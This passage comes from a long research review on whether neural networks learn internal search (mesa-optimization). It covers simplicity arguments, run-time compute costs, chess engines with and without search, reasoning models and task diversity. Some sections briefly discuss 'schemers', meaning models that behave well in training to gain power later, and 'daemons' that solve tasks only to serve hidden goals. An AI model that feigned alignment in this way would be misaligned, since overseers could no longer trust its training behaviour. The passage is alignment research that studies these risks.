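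Shah initially doubted the effect, but the new experiments persuaded him that it was real in at least some situations. He still did not accept Hubinger's conclusion, because he expected powerful AI systems to be trained on more data than they could fit, as was already true of the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Such systems would never pass the threshold, so effects beyond it would not apply to them. He added that the case for mesa-optimization shouldn't depend on double descent, because humans don't pass the threshold either and still count as mesa-optimizers. Shah later preferred an explanation that didn't involve simplicity, and guessed that the arguments in Hubinger's posts would not hold up, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

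### Whether training can reach a search procedure

Even a strong preference for the right kind of simplicity would not produce a search procedure if training couldn't reach one. Hubinger and colleagues described this reachability problem, in which gradient descent misses an excellent network because the networks around it perform badly. They expected it to persist in more advanced systems, since almost every training method then in use improved a model by small local changes.

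By a rough calculation, random changes to a network would produce a search far sooner if its parts were useful separately. Suppose a search has four parts, and each change has a 1% chance of supplying any particular part. If each part improves performance by itself, training can keep the parts as they appear, and needs about 208 tries on average to collect all four in any order. If performance doesn't improve until all four are present, a single change has to supply them together, which takes about 100 million tries on average. Gradient descent doesn't try random changes, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but it has no slope to follow where partial progress doesn't improve performance.

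Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling on networks that SGD had trained to zero error. Their evidence that the two are similar suggests that reachability has little effect on which solution SGD picks when it finds one easily, because a random sampler has no path to follow. Reachability might matter more for a search procedure that SGD has trouble finding, particularly on a task where heuristics already earn a fairly good score.

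Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* gave another reason to think that the path training takes matters. The report examined whether training might produce "schemers", models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. Some arguments for expecting schemers assume that training selects very strongly for simple goals, whatever path it takes. Carlsmith observed that a model trained to collect gold coins should then end up with the simplest long-term goal available, perhaps something like maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. He was sceptical of this prediction, partly because he doubted that one can ignore the path. The same doubt applies to the claim that training will find a search procedure just because it is short.

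### Genomes and weights

The compression argument works better for evolution than for gradient descent. Evolution shapes the brain only indirectly, through DNA, a route Hubinger and colleagues call an information funnel. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds about six billion bits. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, or more than 16,000 for each bit. The genome therefore cannot specify every connection and has to encode compact rules for building a brain that can learn. Hubinger and colleagues thought this pressure towards compactness might favour mesa-optimizers.

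Deep learning has no bottleneck like the genome, as they acknowledged, because gradient descent sets each weight directly. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, more than 400 times as much as the genome. Vendrov used this contrast to argue that we can learn little about current networks from the example of human evolution, because these networks have far more weights than they need. A network's limited size still exerts some pressure towards compression, but much less than a genome's does.

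Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a funnel might yet appear if a system learned to design network architectures, since a single policy would have to produce designs for many different problems. Vendrov thought one might also arise if developers spread training across many machines with slow connections between them, which would limit how much information the machines could exchange.

One commenter thought Vendrov overestimated the importance of the genomic bottleneck, because search seems so useful to humans that evolution would have favoured it anyway. Vendrov replied that humans succeed mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge across generations, not because individuals are especially good at search. The commenter didn't think the two explanations conflicted. If search is useful enough, the bottleneck matters less, but the argument then depends on how well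 search performs rather than how compact it is.

### How much a shorter description is worth

Carlsmith's analysis of "simplicity" applies to the 2019 argument for search, though his report does not discuss that argument as such. He distinguishes "re-writing simplicity", the length of a network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python, from "parameter simplicity", the number of weights the network uses to carry out the algorithm. The maze example is about the length of a program, but training operates on weights.

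Switching from one programming language to another changes the length of any program by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between them, so theorists often treat the choice of language as unimportant. Carlsmith wasn't sure when this amount could safely be ignored. In the maze example, the illustrative guided search took 4,000 bits and the 200 learned heuristics took 10,000. If translating from an ordinary programming language into network weights takes more than the 6,000-bit difference, the heuristics could take fewer bits than the search when both are written as weights.

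Carlsmith also warned against "trivial simplicity", his term for calling an outcome simple just because it is probable. In that sense, training favours simple solutions by definition, which gives no information about search. He suspected that the Levin bound was close to trivial, because it holds for any probability distribution over weights. Any function that a distribution makes common gets a short code, whatever the function is like. He thought the experiments with Lempel-Ziv complexity were more substantive, since that measure doesn't depend on the network.

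The most compelling reason Carlsmith found for simplicity to matter was that an algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more free for other things that improve performance. The benefit of a compact algorithm is then proportional to the capacity it saves, which may be tiny. In one of his estimates, choosing a simpler goal saves at most 50 weights in a model with a trillion, or one part in 20 billion. If each bit takes one weight, as he assumed there, the 6,000 bits saved by the guided maze search are six parts in a billion of such a model's weights. The saving could be much greater for a harder task that needs a very large collection of heuristics.

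The experiments with random networks suggest a much steeper preference for simplicity, in which the probability of a function roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity. At that rate, a saving of 50 bits makes a solution about 10^15 times as likely. Carlsmith did not assume that training favours simplicity in this way, and the experiments measured the effect only for functions that take at most 128 bits to describe. They also counted bits of compressed output, which can be a poor guide to how easily a network learns a short program, as the identity function shows. The same 6,000 bits could therefore be decisive or negligible, depending on whether the steep preference found for small tables of answers also holds for whole algorithms.

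## Whether run-time search is worth its cost

Running a learned search procedure takes computation, however compact the procedure is. Most networks do a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so a network that uses part of it to compare options has less left for heuristics that training has already tuned. This amortization objection to learned search implies that training will produce search only where comparing options improves the answers more than better heuristics would with the same computation.

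Suppose a chess network can do ten billion operations per move. It could use them all for one careful evaluation of the position, or use 100 million on a cruder evaluation of each of 100 possible continuations. Training will tend to keep whichever method wins more games. Critics and defenders of learned search disagree about which method usually wins more, and about whether the number of operations has to be fixed.

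### What the 2019 paper conceded

Hubinger and colleagues accepted part of the objection. They expected a penalty on running time to shift optimization work into training, which would produce useful heuristics in advance. Most networks have an implicit time penalty because they must finish computing by the time they produce an output.

Memory weakens this penalty. A recurrent network can pass intermediate results from one time step to the next, so a maze network that can wait before moving could explore part of the maze in the first step and continue in the second. Hubinger and colleagues thought this would make search more likely. They also considered networks that keep information between episodes, which they called completely hypothetical in 2019.

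"Risks from Learned Optimization" notes that x, the optimization a network does at run time in the paper's toy model, must have some maximum because the network has limited computing power. This limit can be much tighter than the limit from training effort. If a network searches by checking candidates one at a time, each extra bit of optimization doubles the number of candidates. In the earlier example with 200 instances, the best network did 100 bits of search, which would take about 10^30 checks. A network that can check a million candidates gets only about 20 bits. Building that ability takes 400 of the 10,000 training bits, and the rest provide 48 bits of tuning per instance, for a total of 68. The total would be 100 bits with unlimited run-time computation and 50 without search.

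Search therefore still helps in the toy model, but by much less. The model also leaves out the computation that the million checks use. If the checks left the network too little computation to run the heuristics that supply the other 48 bits, it could do worse than a network that didn't search.

Amortization can also affect what a searching system aims at. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that people don't care directly about spreading their genes. If they did, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. Evolution did this work in advance by giving people a dislike of pain. By the same reasoning, Hubinger and colleagues called a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword". It might make search less likely, but where search arose anyway, it would favour a network that pursues a substitute for the training objective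 that takes less computation to pursue.

### How to charge for time

The effect of a time penalty depends on its form. Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, devised a measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits:

Levin's measure = length + log₂(number of steps)

The logarithm comes from a method that finds programs by running all of them in parallel. Each program's share of the computer's time halves with every extra bit of length. A program of length L that needs t steps therefore finishes after roughly 2^L × t total steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is L + log₂ t.

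In an example invented for this report, two programs solve the same task equally well. One is a 500-bit search program that runs for 2^40 steps, and the other is a 5,000-bit collection of heuristics that runs for 2^10 steps. At a billion steps a second, the search takes about 18 minutes and the heuristics take about a microsecond.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Levin's measure | Length plus one bit per 2^20 steps | Possible under a cap of 2^20 steps? |
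|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 500 | 2^40 | 540 | 1,049,076 | No |
| Heuristics | 5,000 | 2^10 | 5,010 | About 5,000 | Yes |

Levin's measure favours the search by a wide margin, because doubling the running time adds only one bit to the score. The search would have to run for 2^4,510 steps before the two programs scored the same. A penalty proportional to time gives the opposite result unless one bit of length counts for more than about 244 million steps. Under a cap of 2^20 steps, about a millisecond, the search can't finish, so its short description doesn't help.

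An ordinary neural network is closest to the case with a cap. It has a fixed number of layers and does the same amount of computation on every input, so it can't exceed its limit or save computation by finishing early. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov made this point, saying that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed and selects for small weights. A search that uses good heuristics to check fewer options might still fit within the same 2^20 steps.

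### Whether the smallest circuit would search

Circuit size reflects both description length and running time, because every gate adds to the description and to the computation. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, and neither is the circuit with the fewest layers. They called the conjecture speculative.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had asked a related question in 2018 in *Open question*. He wanted to know whether the smallest circuit for a problem could be a "daemon", a system with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so serves those goals. He suspected that it could not, because a daemon has to work out whether it should perform well, and a circuit that performed well without this reasoning would be smaller.

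Christiano's intuition is less persuasive when applied to search in general. A daemon's decision about whether to cooperate adds nothing to the answer, so a smaller circuit can leave it out. But comparing routes through a maze helps to find the answer, and there may be no way to find it with less computation. Christiano had no proof even for daemons. He noted that a daemon's computation might be so scrambled, as in an encrypted program, that no efficient method could extract the useful part. He also thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic training involves a strong preference for simplicity.

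In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (September 2019), Hubinger gave a reason to think that the smallest circuit would sometimes search. Suppose each problem consists of some labelled images and a new image to classify. A circuit that must solve every such problem may need to learn from the labelled images, which means searching through possible classifiers, as engineers do when they train one. A lookup table would be smaller for a few problems, but it grows with each new problem and the learning circuit doesn't. For the same reason, the maze circuit became smaller than its table at about 2,400 mazes.

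This reasoning goes against the conjecture that Hubinger and his co-authors had published three months earlier, at least if learning from examples counts as search. But he didn't prove that there are tasks for which the smallest circuit performs a search. His formal argument assumes a set of such tasks and then derives what could go wrong inside the circuit.

A commenter questioned whether run-time search is worth the computation. The commenter argued that engineers use machine learning to recognise images because they don't know how to write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster if they could find it. The smallest circuit is by definition the best one that exists, whether or not anyone could find it, so it could identify which task it faces and run a stored policy for that task. Hubinger replied with the task of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function,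 which is roughly a bowl-shaped curve. For a large enough collection of such functions, he expected something like gradient descent to need a smaller circuit than any lookup table.

The commenter conceded that a table would lose on an infinite set of functions, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to beat a general optimizer on any reasonably structured set. Whether it would probably depends on the set. If every function has the form ax² + bx + c, with a positive, the lowest point is at −b/2a, which can be computed in a few operations without search. Arbitrary convex functions have no such formula. The smallest circuit would therefore search only where the problems share too little structure for a direct method.

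### Vendrov's fixed budget

Vendrov's 2022 argument was about trained networks rather than ideal circuits. In his simplified account, human programmers look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because their time costs much more than the computer's, and they usually end up with an explicit search with a simple objective. Deep learning instead looks for the best approximate answer within a fixed amount of computation. His illustrative network had at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

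These limits leave little room for comparing options. The network can do five billion operations per answer. If judging one candidate takes 50 million, it can judge at most 100, and picking the best of them provides less than seven bits of optimization. The limit of 50 sequential steps also matters, because some calculations can't start until others finish. The outward search from the earlier maze exceeds that limit, since it has to extend its routes 60 times to reach the finish, but searching from both ends would take only 30 steps.

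Vendrov concluded that searching for a policy instead of storing it shortens the description but uses up part of a fixed compute budget, and that any preference gradient descent has for short descriptions is far too weak to make up for this. He was less certain about what networks learn instead, which might be a diffuse bundle of heuristics or something else for which people have no good intuitions.

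Vendrov's claim covered only the evaluation of many candidates, so training might still favour control, including hierarchical control, in which one controller sets targets for others. Training might also produce networks that represent outcomes internally and act to reduce the gap between the current state and a desired one, as a thermostat does. Vendrov thought the difference between search and control would matter less in highly capable systems, because an infinitely efficient search would never consider a bad option and would amount to optimal control.

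He pointed to AlphaStar, which he described as superhuman at StarCraft II, as an example of strong play without search. He thought it very unlikely that it evaluated many possibilities before acting. A commenter answered that heuristics alone could not produce a steam engine without a long process of evolutionary trial and error, whereas people designed steam engines without breeding generations of better engineers. The steam engine example suggests that training can amortize search only for problems that resemble those it has covered, as in StarCraft, where players face the same game every time.

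Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, responded to the problem of how much compute search uses at run time with his points about generating heuristics and splitting up problems. He added that a search can store its solutions to common subproblems. Many goals lead to the same subproblems, such as finding a free hour in a busy week, so one stored solution can save work on all of them. Chess programs do something similar with tables of solved endgames. A system like this computes some answers in advance and searches for the rest, so the choice between search and amortization is a matter of degree.

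Oliver Sourbut, a commenter on Wentworth's post, described how little work a well-informed search can take. A practised problem-solver recognises the type of problem, recalls a method, checks that it will work, and applies it. The solver does the extra work of considering other methods only if the check fails.

A network with a fixed computation budget can't save operations by searching less on easy inputs, because it performs the same number of operations on every input. It needs enough layers for the hard inputs, or it will fail on them. Vendrov later partly changed his mind and came to expect something like A* to emerge in trained systems despite its computational overhead, but he still thought the argument from recursion did not apply to transformers.

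### Look-ahead in a next-word predictor

The same question came up for language models in 2020, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3. A model of this kind does the same amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it predicts. One writer argued in an online post that training could still push it to look ahead.

The writer's example was a rhyming poem about cheeses in which the current line begins "Cheddar is". The obvious next word is "orange", but very little rhymes with it. A poet who had planned the couplet might write "marigold" and end the following line with "old". Beam search can find such continuations by extending several partial texts one word at a time and keeping only the most probable few. The writer reasoned that a model with something like beam search inside it would give "marigold" a higher probability and so predict the poem better, which training would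 favour. Beam search also needs relatively few sequential steps, which suits a transformer.

A sceptic replied that predicting text is more like forecasting the weather than playing chess. Writers tell readers things the readers couldn't have guessed, so a model's predictions get worse the further ahead it looks. A model that guesses each word correctly half the time, with independent errors, gets five words in a row right about 3% of the time. The sceptic therefore thought that looking far ahead would gain little and use up many of the network's weights.

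Sceptics also argued that look-ahead can't improve a perfect next-word predictor. If such a predictor gives "marigold" a probability of 0.3, then listing every possible continuation of the poem and adding up the probabilities of those that start with "marigold" would give 0.3 again. The post's author answered that no real model is perfect, and that look-ahead might help during training while the model is still making mistakes. This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that look-ahead could help. Sceptics saw no reason why training would add a separate look-ahead stage to an ordinary predictor for a small benefit.

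Another participant suggested that models take future words into account with less computation than search requires. Choosing between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, and writing most sentences depends on a rough idea of how they will end. A model could handle this by recognising a familiar phrase or kind of sentence, without generating and comparing continuations. The post's author classed this as learned heuristics, like learning which words are easy to rhyme. Someone else tested GPT-3 on "a" and "an" and concluded that it probably did look ahead. But either method could produce this behaviour, and telling them apart takes evidence from inside the network, which researchers began to gather later.

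A participant who worked on language models suggested relaxing the budget. They pointed out that researchers had already experimented with networks that learn to spend extra computation on some inputs, and thought a language model could learn to use extra "pondering" time before producing its next word.

### Go and chess without the tree search

Researchers can measure how much run-time search is worth by switching it off in programs that use it. Board game results are usually reported as Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in eleven games. Ratings are comparable only within the same pool of players.

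Like AlphaZero, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch by playing against itself. According to DeepMind (2017), it beat an earlier version, which had defeated a human champion, by 100 games to none. DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 and the network alone, without look-ahead, at 3,055. Training had therefore put a great deal of skill into the network, but run-time search added more than 2,000 points.

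*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that its chess program is rated 1,658 when the network picks moves without search and 3,251 when it does 100,000 searches per move, which takes an estimated five seconds or less on a consumer graphics card. The gains shrank as search increased. Going from no search to 10,000 searches added 1,456 points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137, enough to score about 69% against the 10,000-search version.

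*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also tests whether more search can make up for weaker heuristics, using a much smaller network trained to imitate the main one. The small network reached 2,873 with 100,000 evaluations per move, while the main network had already reached 3,114 with 10,000, so ten times as much search did not make up for the weaker judgement. These results support neither extreme. Play at one evaluation per move depends entirely on heuristics, and search adds a great deal at 100,000 evaluations, but only a good network makes the search efficient.

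Later chess networks make both sides of the 2019 dispute over AlphaZero without its search look partly right. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament among programs that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Leela was rated 2,292 when it used only the part of its network that proposes moves, 2,418 when it used only the part that judges positions, and 2,858 when it ran 400 simulations per move. Search therefore added 440 to 566 points.

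### Chess networks trained on a search engine's judgements

Ruoss and colleagues also built a chess player designed to rely on amortization. They had Stockfish 16, a conventional search engine, score the available moves in each position from ten million games, which produced about 15 billion training examples. They trained transformers to predict the scores. The largest had 270 million weights and was rated 2,299 in their tournament, about level with Leela's move-proposing network and 559 points below Leela with 400 simulations. On Lichess, an online chess site, it reached 2,895 in fast games, but that rating comes from a different pool of opponents, so it doesn't show that the model was stronger than Leela with search.

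Larger networks rated higher, but with diminishing returns. A version with 9 million weights rated 2,025 and one with 136 million rated 2,259. Doubling the weights again to 270 million added only 40 points, for a rating of 2,299. This doesn't fit easily with the 2019 critic's claim that a large enough bundle of heuristics can reach any level of performance, although limited training data may also have held back the largest model.

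The strongest version of Ruoss and colleagues' "without search" model estimates the value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. In a position with 30 legal moves, it compares 30 candidates, one move deep. This is selection in Vendrov's and Demski's sense, though a tiny amount compared with the tens of thousands of positions AlphaZero examined. The scores the model learned also came from a search engine, so Ruoss and colleagues moved most of the search to the stage before training rather than removing it.

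Later networks were also tested without tree search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes one of them, a 191-million-weight transformer trained on Leela's games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined an earlier Leela transformer, BT4, which has 15 layers and picks a move in a single pass. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated over 2100, but five games against one person are weak evidence of strength. The same paper calls BT4 grandmaster-level, whereas *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) puts networks of this type at up to human master strength.

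A learned network can sometimes judge a position correctly when a deep search doesn't. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a 190-million-weight transformer, set up a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break. After Stockfish examined 11 billion positions, its evaluation still corresponded to roughly a 99% chance of winning. The evaluation stayed that high for over 100 moves, and the game was a draw. Leela was also searching, so the game shows the value of better evaluation within a search. *Chessformer* reports the same pattern with its network in the full Leela program, which then finished ahead of fields that included Stockfish in several tournaments.

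*Beyond Search-Imitation* explains why copying a search may be a poor way to train a player that won't have one. The training games come from a player that searches, and a weaker player without search reaches different positions, which it has practised less. The network also learns to choose the search's move, which may not be the best move for a player without search. For example, a sacrifice may win only if the player finds six exact moves afterwards. A searching program will find them, but a network that has learned only to copy the sacrifice may not. The paper proposes letting the network play itself without search and rewarding it for results.

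These findings support the central claim of the amortization objection, since a network can play very strong chess with one pass or a few dozen, and Hubinger and colleagues had cited chess as a case where heuristics alone don't scale. But every program here that had enough compute to search played much better when it did. A strong network without a programmed tree search could also still have learned to look ahead within a single pass, and ratings can't show whether it has.

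### Models that write out their reasoning

The assumption of a fixed budget became weaker when developers began training language models to reason in writing before answering. The model still does a fixed amount of work for each word, but it can write more words for a harder problem, and each new word can draw on all the words before it. An early example is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024 and followed by o3 in 2025. A 2024 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare lists this written chain of thought as a form of run-time search, alongside beam search, Monte Carlo tree search and "best-of-N", which generates N answers and returns the one that scores best.

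Vendrov's illustrative limits are less restrictive for a model that writes out its reasoning. If each word allows 50 steps in sequence and five billion operations, an answer with 10,000 words of reasoning allows 500,000 sequential steps and 50 trillion operations. The written text also serves as the memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to make search more likely. And because the model applies the same weights for every word, it can repeat a procedure on one subproblem after another, which removes much of Vendrov's reason for setting aside Wentworth's argument from recursion.

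A cap on the steps per word no longer rules out the long search in the earlier example, but if one word allows 2^20 steps, the search's 2^40 steps would take about a million words. In practice, developers and users pay for each word, which is closer to the penalty proportional to time than to the fixed cap. Long reasoning is then worthwhile only when heuristics fail and a correct answer is valuable. Training that rewards correct final answers can therefore favour slow procedures that next-word training could not.

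Reasoning models may not search in the 2019 sense, since they could use the extra text to apply one heuristic after another. When a model does try several approaches and abandon the bad ones, the comparison happens partly in the text and still depends on learned judgement of which approaches look promising. Best-of-N, which generates several answers and picks one, is a clearer case of selection, but programmers supply the search procedure. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds at most ten bits of selection, and fewer if the system misjudges which answer is best.

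Results from chess suggest that extra run-time computation is not enough without good judgement. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) found no language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in language. It names o3, which won a 2025 exhibition tournament between AI models, as the best reasoning model at the game. It also cites an estimate of about 1,700 Elo for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Both are general-purpose models, unlike the 270-million-weight transformer, which only played chess.

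Writing is also a slow way to examine positions. The 2026 chess program runs 100,000 searches in under five seconds. A language model that writes 100 words a second produces 500 words in that time, enough to discuss perhaps a few dozen positions. For a game with exact rules, a short program outside the network searches with far less computation than written reasoning needs. Written reasoning is more likely to be worth the computation on problems where nobody can write such a program, because the rules are unclear or the options are hard to list.

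## What varied tasks select for

According to the variety argument, heuristics can't cover a network's tasks once those tasks are numerous and different enough, so the computation that run-time search requires matters less. In the 2019 toy model, training divides its tuning among N instances, while a network that searches can use its full search ability on each one, so search does relatively better as N grows. The model assumes that tuning for one instance never helps with another, and that a search ability works on every instance without further tuning. Commenters on the original posts disputed both assumptions. Other researchers have since trained networks on different numbers of tasks to see what changes.

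### Objections to the toy model

One commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues was not completely sure, but thought pre-training showed the opposite effect from the post's toy model. In pre-training, developers train a model on broad data so that it can later learn a specific task from a few examples. The commenter reasoned that the more tasks developers want to cover, the more worthwhile it is to do training that serves all of them. They attributed the difference to the toy model's assumption that policies are completely distinct, because GPT-2 did very well on many tasks using the same policy of predicting the next word.

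Any trained network has a single policy if "policy" means the whole rule from inputs to outputs, even a network that stores a separate answer for every task. The argument's model depends instead on whether training on one task improves performance on another. For GPT-2 it clearly did, since translating a paragraph and summarising it draw on the same vocabulary and grammar.

Another commenter disputed the assumption that building a search procedure takes the same effort no matter how varied the environment is. The first version of the post said that optimization "looks the same regardless of what environment it is applied to". The commenter called this "blatantly false" unless the only optimizers are agents like AIXI, an unbuildable theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Humans would not count as optimizers under that definition. A practical optimizer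 needs knowledge of its environment, or it will repeat work that training has already done.

The commenter's example was the satisfiability problem, in which a solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A condition might be "A or B or not C". No known method solves all such problems quickly. If each condition has at most two variables, however, the problem is easy even with thousands of variables, because a solver can follow the implications. Given "A or B", setting A to false forces B to be true. This shortcut doesn't work on the general problem. A good solver for one kind of problem may therefore be a poor one for another, and a model would have to learn the difference in training.

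One author conceded the point, and the claim in the footnote is now limited to relative independence. But the commenter had "the opposite intuition quite strongly" about whether environments differ mostly in how much optimization they require. The commenter didn't think this was worth debating there, and neither of them offered a measurement.

The quantities in the model are also hard to define. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that N depends on how one divides an environment into instances. A commenter asked how P, the optimization that training applies, could be counted in halvings of the search space when the method is gradient descent. Another suggested measuring P by the share of all weight settings that score at least as well as the trained network. This defines P differently from the paper, which ties it to the number of training steps. A million extra steps that barely improve the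 score would add almost nothing to the second commenter's figure.

N also doesn't measure what the tasks contain. Hubinger and colleagues thought that tasks involving people might favour search, because predicting people requires reasoning about optimization, and a network could reuse that machinery to do its own optimizing. One reader objected that this reasoning doesn't hold in general. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesize, and one that can reason about arithmetic may still need separate machinery to do a sum. Another thought the post had confused two ideas. A network might consult a model of human planning for information, or it might become a human-like reasoner itself because that is a good way to imitate human judgement. A defender of the second idea thought it might apply to distinctly human work, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction, but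 called it "pretty speculative".

### The model with some tuning shared

The toy model can be changed to include shared structure. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from the 2019 paper or its critics. Suppose that a share s of the tuning helps in every instance, and that training divides the rest among the N instances as before. Each instance then receives

[s + (1 − s)/N] × (P − f(x)) + x

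bits of optimization, where x is the network's own run-time optimization and f(x) is what training spends to make it possible. With s = 0, this is the original model. With s = 1, every bit of tuning helps everywhere, and the number of instances makes no difference.

If c is the coefficient in square brackets and f(x) = x², as in the earlier example, the total is largest when 2cx = 1, so the best x is 1/(2c). The original model has c = 1/N, so the best x is N/2 until the training budget runs out. If 5% of the tuning carries over, c cannot fall below 0.05, so the best x cannot exceed 10. The table uses P = 10,000 bits.

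| Instances (N) | Best x, nothing shared | Best x, 5% shared | Total per instance, 5% shared | Total without search, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 5,250.5 | 5,250 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.1 | 977.6 | 975 |
| 200 | 100 | 9.1 | 552.1 | 547.5 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 509.7 | 504.8 |

With 200 instances, search doubled the total in the original model, but here it adds less than 1%. For a network, 200 instances here are equivalent to about 18 with nothing in common, and the equivalent number never exceeds 20, however many instances there are. More training doesn't raise the best x, just as it didn't in the original model below its cap.

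When asked in the 2019 comments what it meant for x to "dominate", one of the authors explained that as N grows without limit, the tuning term shrinks to zero and only x remains. With a shared part, the tuning term instead shrinks to s × (P − f(x)), about 500 bits in the example, so x no longer dominates.

The result assumes that s stays the same as N grows. This is reasonable when the new instances are more mazes, but not when they are chess positions and tax returns. If s fell in proportion to 1/N, the best x would keep growing with N, at about half its original rate. So the variety argument could still hold under the revised model, but it would depend on how fast the tasks' common structure runs out rather than on how many tasks there are, and that is much harder to determine for real training data.

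The model can also represent the objection about the resources search requires. Suppose nothing is shared between instances, but 5% of the optimization used to build a search has to be repeated for each additional one. The best x at 200 instances is again about 9, but now tuning is also limited, so search supplies about a sixth of a total of 55 bits. At 2,000 instances it supplies nearly all of a total of about 10. Repeating this work for each environment weakens search, but search still matters, whereas shared tuning makes it unimportant. The GPT-2 comment was therefore more damaging to the variety argument than the objection about resources.

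### The 2020 dispute over learned learning

The 2019 thread touched on systems that seem to get better at varied tasks without storing a policy for each. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on series of related tasks. In one kind of task, the network repeatedly chooses between options, like levers on a slot machine, that give rewards with different and unknown probabilities. The probabilities change from one episode to the next, and the network receives its last action and reward as inputs. When the researchers froze the weights after training and gave the network new episodes, it still shifted towards the better option as each episode went on. Gradient descent could not have caused this shift with the weights frozen, so the network was using its memory of earlier choices and rewards.

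In August 2020, Adam Scholl presented the experiment to AI safety readers as a case of learned optimization. He argued that one learning algorithm had produced another inside the network. If he was right, mesa-optimization could already occur in the systems of the time.

Rohin Shah thought the result was unsurprising. Any good policy has to depend on what the agent has observed, and when the agent can't see something important, such as which lever pays better, the policy has to depend on the history of its observations. He compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong and uses the ball's position to decide how to move the paddle. He couldn't imagine an intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning that failed to "learn" in this sense. He thought the experiment provided roughly no evidence that a network's weights would encode a search algorithm.

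An agent needs little computation to do well on the lever task. Suppose one lever pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the agent isn't told which is which. An agent that ignores its history averages 50%. An agent that repeats its last choice after a payout and switches after a failure will be on the better lever 80% of the time and average 68%. It only has to remember its last choice and the result. An agent that keeps a running record of both levers and picks the one with the better record approaches 80%. This agent compares options, but there are only two, and comparing them takes a single subtraction. Any gain above 50% would look like learning to an observer.

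Hubinger instead objected that the 2019 definition concerns internal structure, which can't be inferred from a network's ability to adapt. Another participant agreed that some tasks call for very sophisticated responses to what the agent observes, but saw no reason for these to resemble the learning process of a reinforcement learning agent. This participant thought people might mean so many different things that the discussion needed concrete cases.

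Another participant suggested why training might produce an inner learner. If the rewards in training are rare, training improves the network slowly. A network that generated its own more frequent reward signals could adapt faster, so training would favour it. The participant described this suggestion as the 2019 argument with reinforcement learning in place of search.

Abram Demski discussed the result in a post that month, in which he introduced the term "mesa-controller". He accepted much of Shah's criticism. He conceded that the experiment provided only a small amount of evidence and that he had not read the paper closely enough to see that the tasks were as simple as choosing between levers. But he thought Shah had overlooked an important difference between systems that just learn their task, like the Pong player that looks at the ball, and systems that learn how to learn and can pick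 up tasks unlike those in their training. Demski saw these as two ends of a spectrum, with no clear point at which one kind of system turns into the other.

The same distinction was important for GPT-3, which could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. One explanation was that GPT-3 was locating the task, meaning that it had learned the task in training and the examples only indicated which one to do. The other was that it learned the task from the examples. Demski argued that the answer mattered for safety because a system that learns on the fly is much less constrained by its training data than one that only locates tasks, so it has more room to pursue the wrong goal competently. He saw no reason why systems would not keep moving towards learning, so he thought inner alignment problems were probable. Shah replied that he was unclear how anyone could have thought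 about it differently.

By the end, Shah and Demski disagreed more about how much the experiment should change anyone's mind than about the facts. Neither could say where GPT-3 fell on the spectrum from locating tasks to learning them. To find out, researchers would need a task for which they knew exactly what each kind of system would output.

### Counting the tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, built such a task from linear regression. Each problem has a hidden list of eight numbers. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs and one output. The output is the sum of each input times its hidden number, plus random noise. The network must predict the output for each new set of inputs. The researchers trained networks on anywhere from a handful to about a million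 different lists, then tested them on lists they had never seen. Every training sequence used fresh inputs and noise, so a network could memorize the lists but not the examples.

Two ideal strategies give different answers on this task. The memorizing strategy stores every hidden list from training, checks how well each one explains the examples in the prompt, and averages the lists, giving the most weight to those that fit best. It gives the best possible predictions on the training tasks. The general strategy calculates the hidden numbers from the examples alone, using a standard method called ridge regression. It gives the best possible predictions on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

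A version with one hidden number shows how the strategies come apart. Suppose the true number is 2, and the prompt shows that an input of 1 gave 2.1 and an input of 2 gave 3.9. Ridge regression multiplies each input by its output, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared inputs plus the variance of the noise:

estimate = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

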